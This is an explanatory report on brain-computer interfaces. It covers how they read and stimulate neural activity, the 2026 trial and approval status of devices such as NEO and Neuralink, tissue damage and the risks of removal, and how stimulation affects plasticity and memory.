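# Risks of direct neural interfaces: irreversible change and unequal access to cognitive augmentation

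## What brain-computer interfaces do today, and what worries people about them

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links neural activity to a computer without using muscles or the senses. People with paralysis have used BCIs to move a cursor, type, speak through a synthetic voice and close a robotic glove around a cup. A computer science professor coined the term in the early 1970s, and in the late 1990s a patient with total paralysis became the first person to receive an implanted BCI, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office technology assessment for Congress.

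Specialists disagree about what counts as a brain-computer interface. GAO counted only devices that record brain signals and turn them into commands. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the US government's National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, also includes devices that send signals back into the brain. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about risk because much of the worry concerns stimulation. *Reading* means recording neural activity and decoding it into commands, words or estimates of a mental state. *Writing* means changing neural activity by electrical, magnetic, acoustic or other stimulation.

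### One signal out, one pulse in

Suppose a man with a spinal cord injury tries to move his hand to steer a cursor. The command never reaches his muscles, but neurons still fire in his motor cortex, the strip of brain that directs movement. Each firing, or spike, is a voltage change that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode near the neuron detects it, and a chip amplifies the signal, digitizes it and sends it wirelessly to a computer. The implant made by Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, has about 1,000 such electrodes, according to Tesla Mag, a French enthusiast site that relies on the company's own publications.

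Next comes the decoder, the software that turns recorded signals into an output. It measures how often spikes occur within a set window of time, as Signals Blog explained in an account of Neuralink's system. In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's speed to the right is a weighted sum:

$$v = \sum_i w_i\,(n_i - b_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of spikes at electrode $i$ during the window, $b_i$ is the usual number at rest, and $w_i$ is a weight for how closely that electrode's activity goes with rightward movement. In an invented example with two electrodes, electrode A usually records 2 spikes and now records 5, with a weight of 1. Electrode B usually records 3 and now records 1, with a weight of −0.5 because its neuron fires less when the man tries to move right. The sum is 3 + 1 = 4, so the cursor moves right at a speed of 4 units. Working decoders combine signals from far more electrodes,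 often through a neural network, and repeat the calculation many times a second.

The weights come from calibration. The user imagines moving a hand in different directions, and the software adjusts the weights until its output matches the intended movement. At first the user has to attempt the hand movement, but after a few minutes, according to Neuralink, he no longer thinks about his hand and the cursor goes where he wants. Calibration takes a lot of time because every brain's signals differ, and GAO credited AI with shortening it. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that it had pre-trained decoders on 50,000 hours of brain data. Speech decoders work the same way, using attempted speech instead of attempted hand movements. Recovering an intended action in this way, with the user's cooperation and from a part of the brain that surgeons chose for the purpose, is a much narrower task than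 reading thoughts in general.

A stimulator sends a pulse into the brain by driving a small current through an electrode for a fraction of a millisecond. The current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons. Neurons pushed past their threshold fire, and their spikes travel along nerve fibres to other regions. The person sees a spot of light if the electrode is in the visual cortex, or feels a tingle in a finger if it is in the area for touch. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, pulses from electrodes deep in the brain ease tremor.

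Stimulating the brain is less precise than recording from it. A fine electrode can pick out one neuron's spikes, but a stimulating current spreads to many cells around the tip and to passing fibres, including some that nobody meant to stimulate. Stimulation also doesn't require the user's cooperation. A brain-controlled cursor stays still unless the user tries to move it, whereas a pulse takes effect whether or not the user attends to it.

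In a closed loop, the neural activity a device records determines, from moment to moment, the stimulation it delivers. Some epilepsy implants, for example, record continuously, detect the activity that marks the start of a seizure, and deliver a pulse meant to stop it. Doctors set the rule in advance, and nobody approves each pulse. Recording and stimulation can also happen in different places. A brain-surface implant built by Clinatec, a French research centre, helped restore communication between the brain and spinal cord of a man with tetraplegia, who could then stand and walk again. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the company Onward was using the implant in trials together with spinal cord stimulators. Steering a cursor through a brain-computer interface is not a closed loop in this sense, because the feedback the user relies on to correct errors comes through the eyes.

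### Routes to the brain

Developers differ mainly in how close to the neurons they place their electrodes. BrainGate, an academic consortium that built one of the leading BCIs in the early 2000s, puts them into the outer layer of the brain, as do Neuralink and the Texas company Paradromics. Other groups place them under or on top of the dura mater, the tough membrane around the brain. GAO described one type of implant that surgeons insert through a vein in the neck, the approach used by the American company Synchron. Caps and headbands need no surgery.

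| Route | What it can read | What it can write | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes (intracortical arrays) | Spikes from single neurons | Current to a small cluster of cells | Opening in the skull; electrodes enter brain tissue |
| Surface electrodes | Combined activity of many neurons | Current to a wider patch of cortex | Opening in the skull; electrodes rest on the brain or on the dura |
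| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Combined activity of neurons near the vessel | Stimulation still at an early experimental stage | Catheter through a vein; no opening in the skull |
| No implant | Blurred electrical signals, or changes in blood flow and oxygen | Magnetic pulses, weak currents or ultrasound through the skull, with less precise aim | None |

Sensors placed farther from neurons pick up less detail but require less surgery. GAO reported that implants let users control devices faster and more precisely than caps do because they pick up stronger signals. NEO, a less invasive implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, has eight sensors that rest outside the dura, and it drives a glove that closes the hand. The president of Huashan Hospital in Shanghai, which helped lead the trial, told People's Daily Online (*China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for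 medical use*) that the device works without touching brain tissue or damaging neurons. He has an interest in the device's success, but the sensors' placement makes the claim about contact easy to believe.

### Trials and approvals at the end of 2026

China's regulator approved NEO, an implanted BCI, for sale on 13 March 2026 after a trial in 32 patients, and surgeons at Huashan Hospital implanted the first commercial device on 13 July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). The approval is narrow. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) reports that patients must be between 18 and 60 and have a spinal cord injury in the neck that is more than a year old and has been stable for at least six months. They must be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm.

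NEO is the first invasive BCI for movement that a regulator has approved for routine use outside a trial, according to Dhawan (2026) in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*. Chinese and American outlets called it a world first without that qualification, but hospitals have implanted commercial DBS systems, which send signals into the brain, for decades. In July, the Shanghai firm NeuroXess announced that a second Chinese device, a flexible implant that goes under the dura, had entered a fast-track review, as Qi reported in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (2026).

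The commission's staff counted no commercially available implantable BCI in the United States as of September 2026. One American product comes close. Neurotech Reports noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the Layer 7 Cortical Interface, a set of surface electrodes from Precision Neuroscience. But the clearance covers only the electrode array, not a complete BCI for patients to take home.

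Neuralink has gone furthest towards US approval. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the country (Dent, *Neuralink Receives FDA Approval For 'Pivotal' Brain Implant Trial In ALS Patients*, 2026). The trial is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. Candidates must have a reliable caregiver and little or no use of either hand, and should expect to take part for about 24 months (unwire.hk, *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦*, 2026). Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol. More than 30 have joined its earlier studies, up from 21 in January.

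Those were early feasibility studies, in which a company puts a device into a small number of people to find out whether it is safe and useful enough to pursue. Seven of the participants are in Britain, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. A pivotal trial collects the main evidence on safety and effectiveness for an application to sell the device. Even a successful trial would not automatically bring permission to sell, as Silverman (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink would still have to apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices, and the commission's staff put the review of a new brain implant at 12 to 18 months. If the FDA wants the full 24 months of data first, an American sale before about 2030 looks unlikely.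 This date is only calculated from the published figures, and a trial with a shorter main endpoint would bring it forward.

Paradromics is a stage behind. Surgeons at University of Michigan Health completed the first long-term implantation of its Connexus device in June 2026, in an early feasibility study at three American hospitals. Paradromics (2026) announced that the participant now talks through synthesized speech, sends text messages and makes phone calls. The FDA has since allowed the company to recruit nationwide; previously, participants had to live within a four-hour drive of a study site.

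### Patients, and the healthy users who do not exist yet

All these devices restore something that illness or injury took away, or offer a way round the loss. Neuralink's implant does the latter, since it neither cures ALS nor restores arm movement. Augmentation means raising a healthy person's abilities above their own normal level, and no healthy person has a BCI implant for that purpose. According to GAO, this is because the risks of brain surgery limit trials to people with severe disabilities. Some participants play video games with their implants, but this gives them back a pastime without raising their abilities above the ordinary. The term "augmentation" can be misleading, as when People's Daily Online described NEO as a system for "hand motor function augmentation", though its purpose is to restore a weak grasp.

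Some developers openly want to go beyond treating patients. Paradromics describes its business as restoring and enhancing human capabilities, and hopes eventually to extend human intelligence through AI. Musk has talked about implants for people with no health problems, a use that Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* called "farther off". The commission's staff wrote about soldiers controlling swarms of drones. For now, research on uses in work, defence and entertainment centres on wearable devices, so any claim about how an implant would help or harm a healthy person is extrapolated from patients.

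Most of today's BCIs also only read brain activity. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active studies, one on controlling devices and one on speech, and both record without stimulating. A study on restoring sight, which would require writing to the brain by stimulating it, is still "upcoming", and the company lists a visual implant in a blind cat as preclinical work. NEO and Connexus also only read. Evidence about how writing affects people therefore has to come mostly from older stimulators such as DBS, whose users have an illness that may itself affect mood and thinking.

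### Irreversible change and unequal augmentation

One of the two most common worries about BCIs is that they could change a person or a society in ways that nobody can undo. People use "irreversible" for at least four different situations, and evidence that one of them occurs does little to show whether the others do.

*Physical irreversibility* is damage or change in tissue that remains after surgeons take the device out. A deep cut heals, and the scar stays.

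*Functional irreversibility* is a lasting change in ability, mood or sense of self that switching the device off does not undo. Such a change may be welcome, as with learning to read, after which a person can no longer see a street sign as only shapes. Fudan University, to which Huashan Hospital belongs, described a NEO patient called Dong who trained with the implant and glove for at least six hours a day. He later wrote his name without the device, using his left hand to steady his right. The hospital saw signs of rewired nerves in several patients. Its account does not separate the effect of the implant from that of the training, although the patients' recovery had stalled for three or four years before the trial.

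*Practical irreversibility* means that a device can be removed or shut down, but the user would lose so much that this is not a real option. For example, a patient who can speak to his family only through an implant would lose that ability if it were removed.

*Social irreversibility* occurs when a society depends so much on augmentation that neither individuals nor governments can easily go back. Smartphones are a mild example. Once banks, employers and railways assume that everyone carries one, a person who gives it up is mainly cut off from them, and no ministry could bring back all the old ticket counters within a month. Researchers can look for physical, functional and practical irreversibility in today's patients, but social irreversibility would require many healthy users, so for BCIs it remains a conjecture.

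The other worry is that augmentation, if it ever works, would go to those who can pay. Part of the concern is positional advantage, a benefit that exists only because others lack it. If one of two candidates for a job buys a faster memory, the other's chances fall even though her own abilities haven't changed. If both buy it, neither gains an advantage over the other, but both now have an implant. This competition could also make augmentation harder to reverse, because people who gain nothing from a device may still be at a disadvantage if they give it up. These concerns assume an implant that noticeably improves a healthy mind, and no implant has been shown to do that.

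Either worry could be justified and still be minor compared with the dangers of independent AI, meaning an AI system that pursues tasks itself and is not part of any person's brain or body. A scar in the cortex is a real injury, but it affects one patient who agreed to surgery, and Neuralink's participants and NEO's trial patients together number sixty-odd people. Independent AI can affect people who never agreed to anything, and an operator can copy it without a surgeon. The harms may also differ in kind, since a lasting change to someone's sense of self has no obvious counterpart in software that runs in a data centre. Ranking the harms only by size could miss what matters about such a change. Showing that a BCI can do harm does not establish how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach or whether anyone could reverse it, compared with what independent AI might do.

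## What an implant does to brain tissue, and what removal leaves behind

Physical damage is the easiest kind of irreversible change to check, because surgeons have removed BCIs from people and examined what came out with them. Most of the evidence concerns the Utah array, which BrainGate has used in its trials since 2004. It is a silicon chip 4 mm square with stiff spikes, 96 of which record. The surgeon lays the chip on the motor cortex and uses an air-driven tool to push the spikes through the brain's innermost membrane into the upper layers of cortex.

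### From insertion to scar

Capillaries run all through the cortex, so inserting an array of a hundred spikes cuts some of them, and a little blood leaks out. Usually this has no visible effect. But *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) describes one man in whom surgeons saw about 2 ml of blood around one of his two arrays, more than they would expect. Four days later he had two seizures, although an earlier head injury had probably raised his risk.

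Microglia, the brain's immune cells, then gather at the wound. Astrocytes, which normally support neurons, swell and pack together around it. This reaction would largely die down if the spike were removed immediately, but because it stays, the cells form a lasting sheath around it. Woeppel, Hughes and colleagues (2021) write in *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* that the sheath separates the electrode from the neurons, while inflammation damages healthy cells and may leave a zone around the implant where no neurons survive. They cite one patient whose brain tissue was substantially damaged after seven months with an array, and whose recordings had also weakened. An electrode can pick out a single neuron only within about a tenth of a millimetre, so even a thin scar can interfere with recording.

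The membranes around the brain react too, and can grow beneath the chip and lift it. Sometimes they push it out of the brain altogether, which accounted for nearly 30% of long-term device failures in monkeys. The device also deteriorates. Its plastic insulation can crack and peel, letting current leak out along the shaft, and the metal at the tips can erode.

Stimulation seems to add little to this physical injury if the current stays within tested limits. In monkey experiments that Woeppel and colleagues cite, neuron loss near the electrode tips was no greater after six months of frequent stimulation than after insertion alone. The effects of stimulation on memory or mood are a separate question.

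Softer materials reduce the reaction without preventing it. Brain tissue moves slightly with every heartbeat, and a rigid probe doesn't move with it. Neuroscience News' *Designing Implants that Don't Scar the Brain* describes an experiment in which Corinne Orlemann and her colleagues put 103 probes into 32 mice. Some probes were made of stiff silicon and others of polyimide, a flexible plastic. The researchers varied the probes' width and thickness, fixed some to the skull and left others floating, and measured lost tissue, surviving neurons and immune cells at each depth of the cortex. Polyimide caused fewer lesions and a weaker immune response than silicon. Making the probes thinner or letting them float helped much less than the researchers had expected.

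Some earlier studies found almost no reaction to soft probes. Roxana Kooijmans, the team's tissue specialist, thinks they missed it because of their methods, including how they sliced the brain. The immune response was strongest where the probe entered and at the boundary between the cortex and the white matter below. The response at the boundary may matter less for Utah arrays in people, because human cortex is 2 to 4 mm thick and a 1.5 mm spike should usually stop short of the white matter.

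### Six arrays under the microscope

Woeppel and colleagues examined six Utah arrays that surgeons had removed from two people. The first participant had two platinum-tipped arrays for 987 days, until the skin drew back from the pedestal, the connector that passes through the scalp. The second had four arrays for 182 days, two with platinum tips and two with iridium oxide tips. Surgeons had placed these four further back than intended, and they implanted a new set two months after removing the pedestals.

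| Platinum-tipped arrays | First participant, 987 days | Second participant, 182 days |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes with damaged tips | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Electrodes with damaged shafts or insulation | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| Electrodes covered in tissue | 72.4% | 50% |

In both participants, the recorded spikes grew taller for about a month and then shrank. Median spike height fell by 52% over 550 days in the first and by 14% over 90 days in the second.

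These findings are consistent with scarring and wear increasing over time, but two people are too few to establish how fast. The arrays also sat in different parts of the cortex, and the researchers cleaned only the first participant's arrays with enzymes before looking for damage. The 50% figure is particularly hard to interpret, because tissue covered every electrode they could score on one of the second participant's platinum arrays and none on the other. Woeppel and colleagues concluded that the brain's innermost membrane had come out with the covered array, because the blood vessels in the tissue matched a photograph of the brain's surface taken before implantation and the array had recorded strong signals from inside the cortex. At least some of the apparent scar was therefore living tissue torn away during removal.

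The two iridium oxide arrays had also delivered stimulation, over seven sessions. On one array, 21 of 28 scored tips were damaged, compared with 2 of 28 on the other. The more damaged array had reached more negative voltages, averaging −1.7 volts compared with −1.1. At voltages more negative than about −0.6 volts, current can start to split the water around an electrode, which releases hydrogen and changes the acidity. That limit comes from laboratory tests and doesn't carry over exactly to the brain. On the more damaged array, damage rose with the charge delivered beyond the limit.

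The damaged electrodes recorded as well as the intact ones, perhaps because the stimulation only loosened the coating, which then came off during or after surgery. Any metal that flaked off earlier would have stayed in the brain.

### Seven years of signals

Scarring doesn't necessarily stop an implant from recording neurons. On 26 November 2026, BrainGate's researchers published an analysis in *Nature Medicine* of 2,289 recording sessions from 20 arrays in 14 people. Some implants still recorded neurons after as long as 7.3 years, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae. On average, the arrays picked up single neurons on 35.6% of their electrodes, or about 34 out of 96, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period.

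This looks much better than the 52% fall in Woeppel and colleagues' first participant, but the figures measure different things. If a spike loses half its height but still stands out from the noise, the electrode still counts as recording a neuron.

Results also varied a lot between arrays. Three of the 20 lost much of their signal within a year. Another picked up few single neurons but still carried useful information about intended movement. Of 14 arrays tested for decoding, 11 stayed useful for as long as the person took part. Only three scored above 70% for accuracy in a comparison with able-bodied people using a mouse. BrainGate's own team did the analysis retrospectively, using early trials that had no comparison group and leaving out people who joined between 2021 and 2025.

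Other designs have also lasted, though the evidence for them is thinner. Paradromics announced in October that its electrodes had recorded stably in two sheep for more than four years, without the arrays shifting. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2024) describes a person with ALS who used an implant at home for seven years, but less and less after the sixth. ALS destroys neurons, so the disease may cause such a decline even if the device works perfectly.

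A lasting signal is only an indirect guide to harm, because it shows that some neurons near the electrode survive but not how many died.

### Six serious events in 33 years

Rubin and colleagues counted every medical problem in the 14 people who received BrainGate arrays between 2004 and 2021. Most of them probably also appear in the *Nature Medicine* analysis, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The researchers linked 68 adverse events to the device or the surgery. About half were skin complaints around the incision or the pedestal, often because a carer had cleaned the site too vigorously. Six events were serious. No event led surgeons to remove a device, killed a participant or left one permanently more disabled.

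Together the participants had carried their implants for 12,203 days, which gives a rate of

$$\frac{6}{12{,}203/365} = \frac{6}{33.4} \approx 0.18 \text{ serious events per implant-year,}$$

or one about every five and a half years. Six is a small count, and chance alone could have made it lower or higher. If serious events occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.39 a year. That is anything from one event in 15 years to one in two and a half.

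The rate of serious events probably isn't constant, either. Doctors paused one participant's blood thinners for surgery, and three days after the operation he had a blood clot in the lung. Two others had seizures on the fourth day. Much of the danger comes in the first week, so someone who keeps an implant for ten years shouldn't expect 1.8 serious events, which is ten times the yearly rate of 0.18. BrainGate now gives every participant a week of anti-seizure medication.

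One grave event occurred more than 18 months after a man received his array, when he went into a continuous seizure that doctors controlled only after several days in hospital. They never found the cause. His brain recordings pointed to the temporal lobe, some distance from the array, but nobody could rule out the implant. He returned to the research about four months later.

A trial this small can give a rough idea of common problems but can reveal very little about rare ones. No participant had an infection inside the skull, but Rubin and colleagues calculated that they had less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling of the normal risk, using a general-population figure of 1.38 cases per 100,000 people a year. Zero cases in 33 implant-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per 100 implant-years, which is thousands of times higher than normal. The real risk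 may be far lower, but this trial can't rule out a rate that high.

Deep brain stimulation has been studied in many more people. Rubin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 1,714 patients with tremor in which 3.4% had infections, 2.4% had bleeding and 2.3% had seizures. They consider BrainGate's safety comparable, and it may be, but a group of 14 would have no infections about six times in ten even if BrainGate's true infection risk were 3.4%.

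Pooling results from different devices would help, but researchers don't yet collect them in a comparable form. Tu (2026) reviewed implants inside the cortex, on its surface and in blood vessels, and found small, sometimes overlapping patient groups, incomplete long-term follow-up and little information from removed devices. Tu advises against treating any of these designs as generally safe.

### Taking a device out

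Five BrainGate participants had their penetrating arrays removed when they left the trial, and a sixth had only the pedestal taken out. In all five, one of the brain's membranes had grown over the array. Three of the operations went smoothly.

In another, on a woman who had carried her array for more than five years, a piece of tissue about 5 by 5 by 1 mm came out with the device. Microscopy showed that it contained membrane and the outer part of the cortex. She was back home and at her usual activities the next day, and Rubin and colleagues report no effect on her health. Cortex doesn't grow back, so the loss is permanent, even though nobody could detect a consequence.

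In the fifth operation, the tough outer membrane covering the brain had stuck so firmly to its surface around the array that the surgeon thought it unsafe to try to remove the full length of two fine wires. A later scan showed a thin curved line, either a piece of wire or calcium along a wire's old path, which caused no symptoms.

Removal can also be riskier than leaving the device in place. While the man with the continuous seizure was in hospital, his doctors advised against removing the array. They saw no clear medical reason to remove it, and another brain operation could have provoked more seizures.

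Neuralink uses flexible threads, finer than a hair, which a robot inserts one at a time. The threads should scar the brain less than rigid spikes do if the mouse results carry over to people, but they can slip out of place. In the weeks after the company's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, a number of threads pulled out of his cortex, which Neuralink disclosed that May. This left fewer electrodes able to record, and his cursor control suffered until engineers changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals.

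Arbaugh's threads slipped before a mature scar could have formed around them, so their slipping doesn't show that threads come out easily. After several years the tissue might hold them much more firmly, and a surgeon pulling on dozens of very fine threads might break some and leave the ends behind, as may have happened with BrainGate's wire. Because BrainGate is a different device, this is a guess, and only removals from people who have had threads for years could confirm it or rule it out.

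Synchron's device carries its electrodes on a stent, a mesh tube that springs open against the wall of a large vein over the brain. Nothing pierces the cortex, so no scar forms inside it. But the vein's lining grows over the mesh, which holds the device in place and separates the metal from the blood. Removing the mesh later could tear the vein, which drains blood from the brain, or cause a clot.

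Surgeons should be able to stop the recording by disconnecting the electronics in the chest, but the metal stent would stay in the vein permanently. It is still unclear whether they could safely remove a stent that the vein wall has grown over, so this route may prove the hardest to reverse even though it is the least invasive to implant.

### No surgery, but not necessarily reversible

Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, wants to avoid implants in the brain, but its approach is still a research plan. According to its announcement, quoted in *Merge Labs* (Rienzo, 2026), the company plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information by methods that reach deep into the body, such as ultrasound. It has raised $250 million, with OpenAI as the largest single investor.

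Some methods that don't require surgery can still change the brain permanently. A cap that only reads brain activity leaves the tissue as it was when it is taken off, but ultrasound can destroy tissue through the intact skull. Doctors already treat some tremor patients by focusing ultrasound on a small spot deep in the brain to destroy it permanently, though this takes far more energy than a communication device would need.

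How reversible Merge Labs' interface would be depends heavily on its molecules, but the company's description does not include what they are or how they would reach the neurons. If a doctor injected a substance that the body breaks down within days, the user could stop the injections, so the interface would be easier to reverse than any implant.

The molecule might instead be a protein that neurons make themselves after a modified virus carries its gene into them. Researchers have used this approach, called sonogenetics, to make animals' neurons respond to ultrasound. Merge Labs does not commit to it in the statement Rienzo quotes. If the company does use it, nobody could remove the added gene from a great many neurons scattered among unaltered ones, whereas a surgeon can remove an electrode. Neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and don't divide, so new cells would not replace the altered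 ones, which might go on making the protein for years.

In that sense, a genetic change would be harder to undo than an electrode, but it might also matter less. A protein that responds only to ultrasound should do little once the transmitter is off, and the procedure would leave no stiff object in the tissue to sustain a scar. However, the immune system might attack cells that make a foreign protein, or the protein might change how a neuron fires even without ultrasound. Designers could use a gene that works only while the person takes a certain drug, so that stopping the drug would stop production of the protein, though the gene would remain.

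### Why a healthy person should judge the risk differently

BrainGate's participants accepted a risk that their paralysis would get worse. The chance to communicate faster gave them a reason to consider it. Rubin and colleagues cite limited data suggesting that people with ALS write 10 to 20 characters a minute with an eye-tracker, while one BrainGate method reached 90. That is close to what an able-bodied person manages on a smartphone, so a healthy person would not have the same reason to take the risk.

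The group behind the mouse experiment wants to build a visual implant for blind people. In the article carried by Neuroscience News, Kooijmans says that blind people have a relatively good quality of life and ways to live independently, so an implant for them has to be a clear improvement. Damage that doctors might accept in someone with a severe movement disorder would be harder to justify in a blind person, and harder still in a healthy user, who has no disability to relieve.

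The reassuring results may not apply to healthy people either. Rubin and colleagues point out that their participants were already so weak that a slight loss of movement could have gone unnoticed. The woman who lost a piece of cortex already had severe weakness in all four limbs. If a healthy violinist lost a similar piece from the hand area, the effect might be obvious the next time she played.

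By extrapolation, if a million healthy people had such an implant and 2.4% of them had bleeding, as in the tremor patients, 24,000 would be affected. Developers also have a reason to add electrodes, because decoding improves with their number, though with diminishing returns. Each extra spike or thread goes through more tissue. Half of BrainGate's participants had their implants for less than about two years and two months. Even if each implant lasted as long as the 7.3-year record, a healthy 25-year-old who wanted a working one until age 75 would need seven in a row. At each of the six replacements, a surgeon would have to cut through the scar around the old implant or find a fresh piece of cortex for the new one.

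## How stimulation changes memory, mood and the sense of self

A stimulator could change how its user remembers, feels or decides even if the tissue around its electrodes stays healthy. Stimulation makes neurons fire, and neurons strengthen or weaken their connections depending on which of them fire together. The evidence that such changes can outlast the stimulation is strongest for movement in monkeys and much weaker for memory and personality in people.

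### From single pulses to lasting connections

A stimulating pulse usually has two halves. In the human sessions that Woeppel and colleagues describe, the stimulator drove up to 100 microamps through an electrode for 0.2 milliseconds, paused briefly, and then drove half as much current the other way for twice as long. The charges cancel out:

$$100\ \mu\text{A} \times 0.2\ \text{ms} = 50\ \mu\text{A} \times 0.4\ \text{ms} = 20\ \text{nanocoulombs}$$

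Without the second half, charge would build up at the tip and could damage both metal and tissue.

The amplitude, or strength of the current, determines how far the effect reaches. The current needed to fire a neuron rises roughly with the square of its distance from the electrode tip, so doubling the current reaches about 1.4 times as far and takes in about 2.8 times the volume of brain. Nerve fibres fire more easily than cell bodies, so some of the neurons that respond have cell bodies well away from the electrode and only a fibre passing near it. The frequency is the number of pulses per second, which ranged from 20 to 300 for Woeppel and colleagues' participant. Pulses too weak to move a muscle individually can produce a twitch when several arrive in quick succession.

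Most of these effects end almost as soon as the current does. Lasting effects depend on a mechanism that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. The sending neuron releases glutamate, a chemical messenger, onto the receiving one. If the receiving neuron is active at about the same moment, channels in its membrane let calcium in, and the calcium starts a process that strengthens the connection. An electrode can make the receiving neuron active at that moment.

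In *Long-term motor cortex plasticity induced by an electronic neural implant*, Jackson, Mavoori and Fetz (2006) fitted two macaque monkeys with a battery-powered implant. It recorded spikes at one site in the part of the motor cortex that controls the wrist. Within 5 milliseconds, each spike triggered a pulse at another site about a millimetre away. The implant ran day and night for one to four days while the monkeys moved freely about their cages. In one two-day session it delivered an average of 19 pulses a second by day and 9 by night, more than two million in all.

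Before and after each session, the researchers sent a short burst of pulses into the recording site and measured which way the wrist pushed. Over 17 sessions, each with a different pair of sites, the direction of the push shifted by an average of 38 degrees towards the direction that the stimulated site produced. At nearby control sites, it shifted by about 2 degrees. In the session that Jackson and colleagues describe most fully, the change built up over two days and then held for a week. In another, the change wore off six to eight days after the pairing ended.

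The researchers then lengthened the delay between spike and pulse. Delays of up to 50 milliseconds still shifted the wrist's response, but longer delays, up to two seconds, did not. The monkeys received the same kind of stimulation either way, so the shift depended on the timing as well as the current.

The monkeys' ordinary movements showed no noticeable disturbance, though, and the shift appeared only in how the wrist responded to test bursts. A change that lasts a week is also far from permanent. Still, it came after days of stimulation and required no practice, and a patient might have a stimulator for years.

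Lasting changes can also impair performance. In *Plastic changes in primate motor cortex following paired peripheral nerve stimulation*, Habekost, Germann and Baker (2020) stimulated two arm nerves in two macaques for an hour. The monkeys became better at a finger task when the pulses reached the two nerves at different times, and worse when the pulses arrived together.

In stroke patients, the aim is a lasting change. The German company CorTec makes a closed-loop implant, Brain Interchange, meant to help the brain reorganize itself. Surgeons in Seattle gave it to a second stroke patient in February 2026, about six months after the first, according to Ta Nea's *Εμφύτευμα τσιπ στον εγκέφαλο* (2026). UW Medicine's *In brain-implant study, patient breaks through ‘dead end’* reports that the first patient has regained some fine control of his hand. Researchers can't tell from one patient in a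 safety trial how much of that came from the stimulation and how much from practice, or whether it would last without the device. The evidence is somewhat better for a method that needs no implant. *Advances in mechanisms of neuroplasticity induced by multimodal closed-loop brain–computer interfaces* describes a trial in which 19 stroke patients used a BCI that stimulated their arm muscles through the skin, and they still had their gains 12 weeks later.

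Stimulation also affects cells in ways that spike recordings don't show. In August 2026, American researchers published an experiment on brain tissue that surgery patients had donated and the team had kept alive for several days. Pulses like those used in DBS made the neurons fire more in sync and switched on sets of genes in both neurons and astrocytes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أدمغة بشرية حية تكشف كيف يغيّر التحفيز الكهربائي نشاط الخلايا والجينات*. The researchers saw similar patterns in tissue from people who had received stimulation before surgeons removed it. They don't yet know how years of stimulation would affect these genes.

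The longest record of stimulation inside the human cortex comes from the sensory cortex, where pulses produce a feeling of touch. Woeppel and colleagues cite a participant who received such stimulation over five years. The stimulated arrays recorded as well as the others, and the participant became better at detecting the pulses. In monkeys, similar stimulation did not impair tasks that depend on touch. These results are reassuring about touch, but the human results come from one person, and none of the results cover mood or memory. The improved detection may itself be a small, harmless functional change.

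### Better memory, for about an hour

Memory is an obvious target for augmentation, and researchers have already improved it in some patients. The main experiments involved people with epilepsy whose surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to locate where their seizures began. The researchers used those electrodes for a few sessions before the surgeons removed them.

Early results conflicted on whether stimulation improves memory. Suthana and colleagues (2012), in *Deep-Brain Stimulation and Memory Enhancement*, found that patients were better at remembering locations they learned while their entorhinal region was stimulated. Most information reaches the hippocampus, which forms new memories, through this region. Jacobs and colleagues (2016), in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, delivered 50 pulses a second while patients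 learned locations or words, and found that memory got worse on both tasks. A table in *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists several other experiments in which stimulating the hippocampus impaired memory.

*Neuroprosthetics*, a 2023 review, points out that a steady train of pulses does not adjust to what the neurons are already doing. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to imitate the brain's own signals instead. They recorded from eight patients who looked at a picture and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. From the correct trials, they built a model that used the firing in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, to predict the firing in the next part, CA1. They then stimulated CA1 in the predicted pattern while the patients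 studied new pictures.

Performance on the task rose by 37%. In a later test, patients were 35% better with stimulation at recognizing pictures they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). Both figures are relative to the patients' own baseline, so someone who normally recognizes 40 of 100 pictures would recognize 54 with a 35% improvement.

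The same research group (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) later worked with 14 patients and derived a fixed pattern of pulses for each of five kinds of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and picture category, with almost two improvements for every decline, so stimulation made memory worse in roughly one combination in 13. Nearly all the improvement came in patients who already had poor memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The seven patients with intact memory gained very little.

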